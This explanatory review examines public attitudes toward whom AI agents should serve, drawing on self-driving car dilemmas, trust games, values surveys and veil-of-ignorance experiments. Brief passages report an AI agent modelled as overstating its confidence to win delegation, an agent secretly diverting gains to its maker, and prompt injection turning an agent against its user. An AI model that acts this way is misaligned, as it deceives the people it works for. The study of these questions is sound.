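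People care about fairness to others. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people rated a fair algorithm above a discriminatory one and an "affirmative" one in both settings tested, one of which was hiring.

Whether a self-interested answer counts as bias depends on the question. People asked whether an algorithm is fair should try to set their own result aside, so it suggests bias if those who passed rate it as fairer than those who failed. But someone asked whether they want a rival's agent to bargain against them can say "no" purely out of self-interest and still be answering accurately. Survey questions about "trust" fall in between, because respondents may take the word to mean that an agent is honest or that it will benefit them.

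### What would tell the explanations apart?

Conflicting interests, group loyalty, distrust of machines and question wording could each produce a gap in trust, so the gap alone can't show which is at work. But each explanation predicts that the gap will grow or disappear under different conditions.

| Explanation | Prediction | An earlier result that fits | An earlier result that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
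| Conflicting interests | No gap when both sides gain equally, and usually a wider one as agents improve | Students took a computer's advice more when they expected to be judged together | People coordinated less well with ChatGPT even though both players wanted the same thing |
| Group loyalty | A gap even when nobody's payoff is at stake | People avoided AI from developers with different politics, whatever they thought of its accuracy | A "blue team" label had no detectable effect on how students saw a computer |
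| Distrust of machines | Less trust in AI than in humans on both sides | Bargainers penalised an "AI" about equally whether or not it represented a person | People favoured humans and AI about equally for agreeing with them |
| Question wording | A gap that shrinks with information and reflection | Polls about banks' use of AI found more unease than polls about personal use | Humanlike language made no clear difference to opinions of AI |

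The games with ChatGPT help test the first explanation because the players' interests conflict in some games and not in others. In Dvorak and colleagues' coordination game, both players earned more if they picked the same planet, so neither had any reason to mislead the other. Yet the share of people who picked the most popular planet was 9 percentage points lower with ChatGPT than with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, cooperation was only 7 points lower with ChatGPT. If people were mainly worried about conflicting interests, the drop should have been clearly larger in the prisoner's dilemma. The results fit distrust of machines better, but they cover only the other side's AI.

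Studies of military AI fit better with an explanation based on conflicting interests, since many Americans wanted AI weapons only if other countries built them. Rivalry might also explain why people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. In the robot contests, students favoured robots on their own team, but the robots' guesses counted towards the team's result, so either loyalty or interest could explain the preference.

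A better test would be to tell people that a rival's agent has become more capable. If they worry about conflicting interests, they should like it less, at least where its success would hurt them more than its failure. If they distrust machines because they think machines do the job badly, they should like it more. If they are only being loyal to their group, their view shouldn't change in any particular direction. None of the studies above ran this test. Anthropic varied the quality of the agents but hid it from participants until after the survey, so it couldn't have affected what they thought of each other's agents.

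Giving people more information is a less decisive test than the table suggests. It may shrink a gap that comes from wording, or one that comes from prejudice if people learn that the rival's agent is harmless. It can also widen a gap that reflects sound judgement, because someone who learns that the other side has bought a much better agent ought to worry more.

### Being wary of the right things

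Suspicion can be reasonable in itself and still be too strong. The stag hunt from Dvorak and colleagues' experiment shows where the line would be. Two cooperators earn 8 points each and two defectors 4, while a lone cooperator earns 1 and the defector 5. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the expected earnings are:

cooperate: 8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q

defect: 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q

Cooperating earns more points on average when q, the chance that the other player cooperates, is above one half. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30% of players who defected against it would have earned 5 points instead of 8. Some caution was understandable because they had never seen it play. But 24% of players defected against humans too, and the additional 6 percentage points of defection against ChatGPT were a mistake.

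In the trust game, by contrast, caution was sensible, because ChatGPT sent back little. A person who became more or less suspicious of other people's agents across the board would do better in one game and worse in the other. To do well in both, they would need to know what the agent does in each, and the players never found out.

Players rated open delegation slightly above neutral for appropriateness (2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4), so their extra caution wasn't a punishment for delegating. But they expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a human. Dvorak and colleagues put the expected kindness at 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.66 for a human, on an index from 0 to 1. They say that experience from repeated games might correct a mistaken belief like this. In the group bargaining experiment, however, the penalty against supposed AIs did not reliably shrink over ten rounds.

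### Trusting one's own agent too much

The own-side gap can also be too wide because people overrate their own agent. In the invented negotiation, a principal who believes their agent succeeds 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, expects to gain 8.8 but will gain 5.2 on average, an error of 3.6. A principal who makes the same mistake about a rival's identical agent expects to lose 5.6 instead of 4.4, an error of 1.2. With these payoffs, overrating one's own agent distorts the gap three times as much as overrating the rival's.

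Anthropic's market suggests that people are poor judges of how well an agent has served them, even when they can compare agents. Participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered the survey. Haiku did worse than Opus on most objective measures, but people were not significantly less satisfied with its deals. Seventeen people preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

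The equal fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other meant unfair to the buyer, deals in which Haiku sold for too little and deals in which it paid too much would cancel out in the average. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but they don't directly show overtrust either, because Anthropic doesn't report how good people thought their agents were. Still, people who can't tell a weak agent from a strong one will find it hard to trust each the right amount.

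People can also easily credit an agent for the wrong thing. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers earned, and they didn't save buyers money either.

An agent may also serve someone besides its principal. Suppose the agent in the invented example succeeds 90% of the time, but passes 3 of the 10 points it wins to the company that made it, perhaps by choosing suppliers that pay the company a commission. The principal's expected gain falls from 8.8 to 6.1, while the rival still loses 5.6. A principal who doesn't know about the commission will overrate the agent, even if they judge its success rate correctly. Anthropic warns that in commercial markets, outsiders might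 also use prompt injection to turn a person's own agent against them.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that can overstate its confidence to persuade a user to give it a task. In the model, the user updates their opinion of the agent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the user delegates the task, the result is part of that evidence. If the user does the task alone, they learn nothing about how the agent would have done, so they don't find out whether it exaggerated.

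The agents' behaviour in the model came from experiments with AI agents. A less able agent exaggerated less than a more able one, but both responded similarly to how much the user trusted them. The researchers told the agents how much weight to give each of two rounds, so the results are evidence about how agents act under such incentives, not about how often people's own assistants mislead them.

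Other evidence suggests that people trust AI agents too little. In Zhu and colleagues' trading game, the AI's offers created more combined value for the two trading partners than offers players wrote themselves, whichever kind of help the players had. Players gave up some of that value when they overruled the AI.

These findings are compatible because deciding whether to hand over a decision is different from judging the results. People may be too reluctant to let a good agent act and still be too easily satisfied with a bad agent's results. A survey that measures only how much people trust "their" agent would not separate these two tendencies.

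## Do people want an AI to serve its user or everyone?

People seem to want both. Most people tell researchers that a self-driving car should save as many lives as possible, even if its passenger dies, but the same people would rather buy a car that protects them. There is less evidence on language models, because studies have mostly asked people what they want as users, not as people a user might harm.

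A self-driving car can be aligned with its user's interests, by protecting its passenger above all else, or with the interests of everyone on the road, by minimising deaths. A respondent has a positional preference if their answer depends on whether they imagine sitting in the car or standing in front of it.

### The car that would kill its passenger

The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016). In six online studies, 1,928 Americans read about a self-driving car that could not stop in time. It could drive on and kill the pedestrians in its path, or swerve and kill its passenger.

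In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but 67% expected carmakers to program cars that way. In the second study, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people the car could save.

The third study asked people to imagine themselves in the car, some of them with a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral on average, though less so with a relative on board. But they did not want to buy a car that would do it. The table shows the median answers to this and other questions, on scales up to 100.

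| Study | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far should cars minimise deaths instead of protecting the passenger? | 85 |
| 3 | How likely are you to buy a car that protects you and your relative? | 50 |
| 3 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you both to save more people? | 19 |
| 6 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government does not regulate this choice? | 59 |
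| 6 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths? | 21 |

The fourth study comes closest to measuring an own-side gap, because the same people judged the same car for themselves and for others. Participants divided 100 points among several ways to program a car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when participants considered which car to buy.

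Participants did not favour the obvious solution, a law that makes all cars follow the same rule. In the fifth study, they rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. Their support for legally enforcing it was higher for algorithms than for human drivers, but below the midpoint for both, so the reluctance isn't specific to machines. People seem to admire dying for strangers without wanting the state to require it.

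Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, self-driving cars would prevent 900 of those deaths (in line with the optimistic estimate the researchers cite), and making the cars minimise deaths would save another 10 people a year. If the law delayed the cars by a year, it would take 90 years to make up for the 900 lives lost. But the argument depends on people acting as they say they would, and nobody in the studies was buying a car. The researchers describe the answers as public sentiment at the beginning of a new issue. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) similarly warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these.

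### Changing places

In most of Bonnefon's scenarios, people were either in the car or not involved in the accident. Other researchers have since randomly assigned people to be the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, studied the simplest case, in which the car must sacrifice either its one passenger or one pedestrian. In their first study, which analysed answers from 609 Americans, 32.4% of those in the passenger's place chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those in the pedestrian's place. People favoured themselves, but only by about ten percentage points, and two thirds of those in the passenger's place chose to sacrifice themselves. Time pressure made a bigger difference. When people had to answer within about five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed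 the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% when they had longer.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Bonnefon's second study, in which only 23% approved of sacrificing one passenger for one pedestrian. Among Frank's observers, who had no part in the accident, 69% chose to sacrifice the passenger. A preference for the car to take action, whatever the outcome, probably doesn't explain the difference, because the answers hardly changed when Frank and colleagues reversed the scenario so that the car would kill its passenger unless it swerved. The two teams' results differ by far more than the ten points between passengers and pedestrians, so a single survey of this kind is a poor guide to how many people hold either view.

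Taking the passenger's or the pedestrian's place has a more consistent effect. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested this in four experiments with 1,390 people in Germany, reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. Two experiments weighed one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two weighed one pedestrian against up to ten passengers. In all four, people in the pedestrian's place were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger's place were the least willing.

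But the "passengers" and "pedestrians" came closer to agreement when more lives were at stake. Most people in each group would die to save several in the other.

People may only have wanted to look noble, so Mayer and colleagues asked another 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. About a third simply said whether the car should save the pedestrian by killing the passengers, and 41.0% of that group said it should.

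The others answered in a way that hid their opinion. They saw the same statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. Nobody could tell from this what a particular person thought. But about 15.8% of Germans have birthdays in those two months, so the researchers could work out the share for the whole group. If a share s of people want the car to save them, the share who answer "both or neither" should be:

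0.158s + 0.842(1 − s)

If s is 40%, 57% of people should give that answer. If many people were hiding a selfish preference and s was really 60%, only 43% should. This method put s at 40.1%, almost the same as the direct question did. So the other 60% do not seem to have been lying to the researchers, although they may still be wrong about what they would want in a real accident.

In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) varied both the person's position and whether a human or a computer was driving, so their work can help show whether the effect of changing places is specific to machines. In the first of their two studies, 184 people watched accidents in virtual reality. People in the pedestrian's position preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than them. They did not favour themselves in the same way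 when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians, so simple self-preservation does not explain this preference.

Across the two studies, position affected judgements of human drivers more often than judgements of self-driving cars. People also had a stronger preference for self-driving cars to minimise harm than for human drivers to do so. At least in traffic, there is no sign that people favour their own side more when a machine drives, and if anything they expect the machine to be more impartial than a human.

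### Buying, programming and judging

In the studies that varied people's position in the scenario, participants judged what the car should do. Bonnefon's participants also answered purchase questions about what they wanted for themselves, and those answers were much more self-protective. The difference may come from the question people were asked as much as from their position in the scenario.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested something in between. In four experiments, they asked people to program their own car to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, though the risk of injury to those involved affected the choice. A person who programs a car is responsible for what it does, whereas a shopper can take what the manufacturer offers. That might make programmers less selfish than buyers,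 but the experiments do not test this explanation.

Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and their colleagues think that the conflict between what people consider moral and what they would buy is largely a product of Bonnefon's study design. In a 2017 commentary, they point out that some scenarios showed people only the passenger's side of the accident, although car buyers are also pedestrians when they get out of the car. They later told participants that they were equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. According to their review *Moral Decision Making* (2021), the conflict then disappeared, and people became more willing to buy the car that minimises deaths.

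This shows that the answers depend on the position people imagine, but not that Bonnefon's participants had made a mistake. Someone who remembers that they are sometimes a pedestrian has a good reason to want other people's cars to spare pedestrians. They have no such reason to buy a self-sacrificing car, because their own car is unlikely to run them over. Martin and colleagues gave people an even chance of being on either side of the same accident, which no real buyer faces. (Such methods may still be a good way to choose a rule for everyone, which is a separate matter.)

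A car can serve everyone without always saving the most lives, so people who reject a car that favours its owner could still disagree about what should replace it. An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry decided that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. A car that followed this rule would never kill one pedestrian to save five passengers, although most of Mayer's "pedestrians" would accept that. In *All things equal*, an interview study, some experts on self-driving cars also rejected deciding by the number of lives alone, and one argued that those who use the cars take on a responsibility that pedestrians do not.

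### Why both answers can make sense

Some ethicists have suggested letting owners choose how their car behaves in an accident. Martin and colleagues cite the main objection, which comes from game theory. Each owner would choose to protect themselves, which would put everyone in more danger. AI assistants could create the same problem.

Suppose each of 100 people has an assistant that can be either partial or impartial. A partial assistant favours its user, perhaps by grabbing the best appointments or bluffing in negotiations. It gains its user 3 and costs the other 99 people 5 in total. An impartial assistant does neither. If k of the other people have partial assistants, the results for any one person are:

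with a partial assistant: 3 − (5k / 99)

with an impartial assistant: −(5k / 99)

A person ends up better off by 3 with a partial assistant, whatever the others do. Its user ends at 3 instead of 0 if nobody else has one, and at −2 instead of −5 if everybody else does. But if all 100 people make this sensible choice, they all end at −2, whereas they would all be at 0 if nobody had a partial assistant. Once 60 other people have one, even a person with a partial assistant ends below 0.

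Someone in this situation can consistently want an assistant that favours them and a rule that bans such assistants, because the best answer depends on whether the question is about their own assistant or everyone's. Surveys will find that the public wants loyal assistants if they ask only what people's own should do, and fair ones if they ask only what all assistants should do. Neither result would show that people are confused or hypocritical.

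The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It is harder to solve than a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if the others did. Many Americans seem to see AI weapons as a stag hunt. In the assistant example, a user who learns that everyone else has an impartial assistant still gains 3 by having a partial one. Only a rule that binds everyone, or a sense of duty, gets the group to 0.

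The conflict depends on a partial assistant harming others more than it helps its user. If others lost 2 instead of 5, everyone would end at 1 when all assistants were partial, and both questions would have the same answer. People defend lawyers similarly, arguing that everyone is better off when each side has an advocate. If assistants only moved money between people, others would lose what the user gained, and everyone would end where they started, minus the price of the assistant. Which case is realistic probably varies by task.

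The example explains why people might praise one car and buy another, but not why they opposed regulation, since a ban would take everyone from −2 to 0. In reality, people differ. Someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks might lose only 2 from other people's self-protecting cars. They would end at 1 without a ban and 0 with one, so they would have a selfish reason to vote against it. Others may agree with a ban but not trust the government to write the rules. Bonnefon's results can't distinguish between these reasons.

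### What people say they want from AI

The studies of cars asked people to choose between the user and everyone else. Research on AI values in general rarely includes that choice, but it offers some hints about which they would prefer.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia pairs of imaginary AI systems and had them choose one from each pair. Each system had four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy, dignity or sustainability. Each person made eleven choices, which the researchers used to estimate how much people valued each principle.

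People valued privacy most, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity, which mainly benefit people other than the user, came last. This suggests that people who choose as users put themselves first. But the differences were small. By the study's estimates, people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity only about 56% of the time.

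Fairness is also hard to interpret. A third of the participants imagined an AI assessing their bank loan application, and this group valued fairness most. They may have wanted justice for everyone, or just the loan. The researchers call these people users, but the AI works for the bank. Participants who imagined being patients gave more weight to avoiding harm, and they were the ones the AI could harm. Both groups may have been protecting their own interests.

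Principles also mattered less in some countries. The Chinese participants gave privacy only about a third of its average weight and gave the most weight to fairness and transparency.

When Carroll and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of choices, the largest group, 47%, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. But the group may also include people who clicked through the survey without reading it, because they would seem to have no preferences either, and the only attention check came at the start.

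In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked to imagine telling an AI language model how to behave. The question was open, so people didn't have to choose from a list. Their responses averaged about 40 words and came from PRISM, an existing dataset of people's preferences about chatbots. The researchers sorted the answers into more than 50 values.

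| What people asked for | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness, friendliness or care | 23% |
| Keeping people safe | 21% |
| Fairness and social justice | 12% |
| Adapting to the user or the situation | 12% |
| Obedience | 5% |
| Loyalty | 2 people |

Another 18% said that they did not want the AI to be biased or to try to influence them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people who don't mention a value may still want it, especially if they take it for granted. People may therefore care about having a loyal AI even if they ask for an honest one more often. Few people hiring a lawyer, for example, would think to ask whether the lawyer is secretly working for the other side. People also have little reason to think about loyalty when a chatbot is answering their questions, because there is usually no opponent. They might mention it more often if they were instructing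 an agent to sell their house.

The popularity of truthfulness doesn't settle whom an AI should serve either, because an AI can be truthful to its user while helping that user mislead someone else. A user negotiating the sale of a house may want honest advice about what it is worth and also want the agent not to tell the buyer about the damp. People also disagreed about what truthfulness meant. Some wanted facts backed by experts, some wanted to hear every side, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing.

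The question also didn't specify whether people were instructing their own AI or everyone's. It asked for core principles that the model would follow whatever the task, which sounds like a rule for all users. Some people wanted the AI to serve humanity. Others seemed to describe an AI for themselves, such as the person who wanted answers in line with their religious views. Both kinds of answer went into the same table, although in the assistant example, asking what people want from their own AI and asking what they want from everyone's get opposite answers.

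A similar ambiguity affects the training of language models. Developers often show people two answers and train the model to produce more answers like the one they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that these comparisons don't let people separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. The person choosing is usually in the user's position, and people the answer might harm have no say. Developers can add other instructions and tests to protect third parties, but the comparisons alone won't show what those third parties want.

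### When the user might harm someone

The conflict is clearest when a user asks for something that could hurt another person. An assistant can help, help with a warning, refuse, or report the user.

The people surveyed in PRISM disagreed about whether an AI should serve its user or everyone. About 11% mentioned rules that restrict what an AI may say or do. Of these, 65% wanted such rules, 23% opposed them and 11% had mixed feelings. Supporters wanted the AI to avoid helping terrorists or spreading hatred, while opponents complained about censorship and "watered down" answers.

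Some of those in between preferred warnings that the user could override. One person wanted to practise coming out to a transphobic parent, and was frustrated when a model refused to play the parent. The complaint is reasonable, since this person meant no harm, but a model has no sure way to tell which users do.

An experiment could separate the two positions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a former partner's home address. Some respondents would imagine being the user, who wants to return some belongings. Others would imagine being the former partner, who moved away to avoid the user. Each respondent would say whether the assistant should help, warn, refuse or report. A third group could judge as outsiders. Half of each group could read about a human assistant instead of an AI.

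Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment like this on language models. The car studies suggest that people's answers would depend on whether they imagine themselves as the user or as someone else affected, and that many would accept some disadvantage to themselves to prevent serious harm to others. But these studies are a poor guide to whether people would accept an assistant that reports its user, because the cars in them don't report passengers to the police. People might well accept an assistant that refuses their requests and still reject one that informs on them.

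### Whom developers say their models serve

Developers have to choose whom their AI will serve without waiting for better surveys. In 2016, according to Martin and colleagues, the Mercedes-Benz executive Christoph von Hugo assured customers that the company's future self-driving cars would put their passengers' lives first. This promise to serve the user matches what Bonnefon's participants wanted to buy.

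The leading AI companies promise something more qualified. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and a user's instructions are normally the best evidence of that intent. But OpenAI also sets firm limits, and harm minimisation is another of the document's five main values.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explains how the company's Claude models should act and why. It says Claude should act on behalf of its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should also give weight to the interests of others, such as the other party in a conversation, without taking orders from them. It should not harm or deceive third parties for a principal. But the constitution largely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without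 permission, at least for now, because Anthropic doesn't consider Claude's judgement good enough.

Both companies want a model that takes its principal's side but stops short of certain harms to others, much as lawyers do. Neither promises an assistant that gives everyone's interests equal weight. Such an assistant might tell a seller how much its user was willing to pay. The companies also don't promise to put the user above everyone else, since the developer sets limits the user can't remove. These documents describe what the companies intend, and a model may not always behave that way.

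Limited partiality could suit people better than either impartiality or unlimited partiality. Suppose that limits on the assistants in the example reduce the user's gain from 3 to 2 and the total loss to others from 5 to 1. If everyone has a limited assistant, each person ends at 1, compared with 0 with impartial assistants and −2 with unlimited ones. But any one user could still gain an extra 1 by switching to a developer that sets no such limits, and if everyone switched, each would end at −2.

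## Which ways of asking give answers that survive a change of side?

Answers are most likely to hold after a change of side when people choose a rule before they know whom it will help, though many still change their minds once they find out. Other methods mostly address different problems, such as people making up opinions on the spot. The large projects that gather public views for AI companies have mostly asked people to speak as users, so their results are weak evidence of what the same people would accept from someone else's agent.

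### Three kinds of stability

Suppose someone says it is acceptable for an AI agent selling a used car to invent a rival offer to push up the price. Their answer is stable over time if they give it again next month, stable across wordings if they give it when asked about a "bluff" instead of an invented offer, and stable across positions if they give it when they imagine buying the car.

An answer that changes over a month in which the person learned nothing new was probably a guess, and one that changes with the wording alone shows a framing effect. Both are reasons to trust the survey less. But a person can want the invented offer when selling and object to it when buying, and give those same answers every time they are asked. More careful questions won't remove that change, because it isn't a measurement error.

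### What poll totals hide

Suppose 1,000 people answer two questions, and 600 accept an AI agent acting for them while 350 accept one acting for a rival. From these totals alone, the number who changed their answer could be anywhere from 250 to 950.

The totals can't settle it. If a is the number who accept both agents, then 600 − a people accept only their own and 350 − a accept only the rival's, so the number who changed is:

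(600 − a) + (350 − a) = 950 − 2a

The number of people who changed their answer could range from 250, if all 350 people who accept the rival's agent also accept their own, to 950, if nobody accepts both. So the same totals could come from a public in which three quarters of people hold both sides to one standard, or from one in which almost nobody does.

Only the paired answers can narrow this down. Here is one invented possibility, in which 350 people changed:

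| | Accept the rival's agent | Reject the rival's agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept their own agent | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Reject their own agent | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Most experiments on self-driving cars also put different people in each position, so they can't show how many people would change their answer if they switched. In Frank and colleagues' first study, 32.4% of people answering as passengers and 22.8% of those answering as pedestrians would have the car kill the pedestrian. Given those figures, anywhere from about 10% to 55% of people might have changed their answer if each group had also answered from the other position.

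### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls made the "veil of ignorance" famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people agree on principles for a society without knowing which position they will occupy in it, such as whether they will be rich or poor. Rawls expected them to protect whoever would end up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to pick whatever gave the best average result, since each could turn out to be anyone.

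Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this into an exercise that takes a few minutes. In one of their seven experiments, people considered whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. One group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, which gave them a five in six chance of living if the man was pushed and one in six if he wasn't. They said what they would want if they thought only of themselves, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. They approved of pushing more often than people who had skipped the exercise. The exercise had similar effects in a medical dilemma and in a real decision about which charity should get a donation.

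The self-driving car experiment, with 735 people, had a stricter comparison. A car could kill its one passenger or nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, while the comparison group did similar arithmetic with a nine in ten chance. Afterwards, the veil group was more in favour of programming cars to minimise deaths. The reversed odds may have pushed the comparison group towards favouring the passenger, which would exaggerate the difference. But the team's simpler experiments, which compared the veil with no exercise at all, found a shift in the same direction.

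These positions were hypothetical, but *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) examined a real one, the participants' own age. During a peak of the pandemic in the United States, the researchers asked whether it was acceptable for a doctor to give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Some participants first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient. The table shows how many of the 1,256 people in the larger of two studies found it acceptable to save the younger patient.

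| Age of participant | No exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 or over | 33% | 62% |

The youngest and oldest groups were 33 points apart without the exercise, but there was no gap after it. These people knew how old they were when they gave their final answer, so the effect outlasted the exercise, if only by a few minutes.

The figure for older people is uncertain because only 37 of them did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. The researchers excluded the nearly three in ten participants who failed a check. With those people included, 55% of the older group accepted saving the younger patient, still well above 33%. People also apparently can't forget their own position just because they are asked to, since age mattered even during the exercise. When asked what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance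 of being either patient, 83% of the young and 62% of the old chose to save the 25-year-old.

### Rules for an AI assistant

The experiments closest to AI alignment come from Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Over five studies they recruited 2,508 people to harvest trees in groups of four, for a bonus that grew with the harvest. Some fields had many trees and others few. An AI assistant would also harvest, following one of two principles that the participant picked for the whole group. It could help the players who started out worst off, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players on the best fields. Half or so of the participants chose before they learned which field they had, the rest afterwards. (The other three players were really bots, but in four of the studies participants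 thought they were people.)

In the second study, with 890 people, choosing behind the veil multiplied the odds of picking the principle that favours the worst-off by 2.6. If half of the informed participants had picked it, about 72% would have done so behind the veil. The effect was much larger but less precisely estimated in the first study (9.3), and slightly smaller in the third (2.2), where people steered a figure around a field and harvested trees in real time.

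Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether participants would keep their choices when their positions changed. After the round, each participant got a new random field and picked a principle again, this time knowing their position. The relevant answers are from participants whose old principle had helped them but would now leave them out.

| Share in study 2 who kept their principle against their own interest | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
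|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

The veil made only the choice to help the worst-off more durable. About seven in ten people who had picked the biggest harvest abandoned it when it stopped helping them, whether or not they had chosen from behind the veil. A third of those who chose to help the worst-off from behind the veil also switched.

Part of the contrast between 66% and 30% comes from who ends up in each group. The informed participants on poor fields who chose to help the poor fields included everyone who was simply looking after themselves, and those people were always likely to switch. Nobody behind the veil could choose that way, so the exercise may not have made anyone more principled. The practical case for the veil still holds, since a developer wants answers from people who had no selfish reason to give them. The second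 choice was also hypothetical, and participants had just written down their reasons for the first, so they lost nothing by sticking to it and might have felt awkward switching.

The assistant also served the whole group under a rule, rather than acting as one participant's agent. Some participants had better fields than others, but the AI worked for all of them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing an AI that belongs to one of the parties, which would be much closer to a car buyer facing the seller's agent.

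### The same people, before and after

In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked people how a self-driving car should act in a crash, both before and after they learned their own place in it. In the first study, 239 Italian participants considered a car about to hit two of three pedestrians. It could protect its passenger, minimise deaths by sacrificing the passenger, or spread the risk, which gave the passenger a 42% chance of living, two pedestrians 38% each and the third 90%. Participants chose three times. At first they saw only the four survival chances. Then they learned which chance belonged to whom, but not who they were. Finally, half were given the role of the passenger and half the role of a pedestrian in the car's path.

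| Choice | Chances only | Roles shown, own role unknown | As passenger | As pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 4% | 6% | 28% | 5% |
| Minimise deaths | 64% | 52% | 28% | 72% |
| Spread the risk | 33% | 42% | 44% | 23% |

Nearly two thirds of people first gave the impartial answer, which was to minimise deaths, but little more than a quarter of those who became passengers still did. Most of the shift seems to have been towards plain self-protection, which rose from 4% to 28%. But the passengers' most common choice was to spread the risk, a compromise that neither Weidinger's participants nor most people in the car experiments had as an option.

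In a follow-up with 76 people, Bruno and colleagues varied the order of the scenarios and found that spreading the risk became the most popular choice behind the veil. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social networks, so the order may not be the only reason. Still, people who have already imagined being a particular pedestrian may find it hard to then imagine not knowing who they would be, so surveys that use a veil should present it first.

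### What the veil adds to the answer

A veil may create an impartial opinion instead of uncovering one. Telling people that they are equally likely to be anyone affected amounts to telling them to count everyone equally, which is already a moral position. Behind a strict veil, people can't express the view that a car's owner is owed some protection, or that those who bring a dangerous machine onto the road should bear the risk. The Italian results suggest that such views matter to people, because support for minimising deaths fell from 64% to 52% when the only new information was who was the passenger and who was walking.

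The odds used in a veil of ignorance are also open to dispute. Martin and colleagues want even odds of being on either side, because otherwise self-interest could explain people's answers. In Huang's case of one passenger and nine pedestrians, a completely selfish person who is equally likely to be any of the ten should want the passenger to die, since that gives them a 90% chance of living. With even odds, a selfish person has no reason to prefer either side, so a preference for saving the nine must come from concern for others. But even odds also give one passenger as much weight as nine pedestrians together. The choice of odds would matter a lot for AI agents. A landlord's agent may deal with 50 tenants, and respondents could be asked to imagine a one in two chance of being the landlord or a one in 51 chance.

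People behind the veil may also just dislike risk. Suppose four players can expect to harvest 2, 5, 8 and 12 trees, and the assistant can add either 4 trees for the player with the worst field or 6 for the player with the best. Someone with an equal chance of each field gains 1 tree on average from the first rule and 1.5 from the second. But the first few trees may matter more to them than later ones. If a harvest is worth its square root, the rules compare as follows:

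help the worst-off: (√6 − √2) / 4 ≈ 0.26

collect the most: (√18 − √12) / 4 ≈ 0.19

A selfish and mildly cautious person would therefore help the worst-off, with no thought of fairness.

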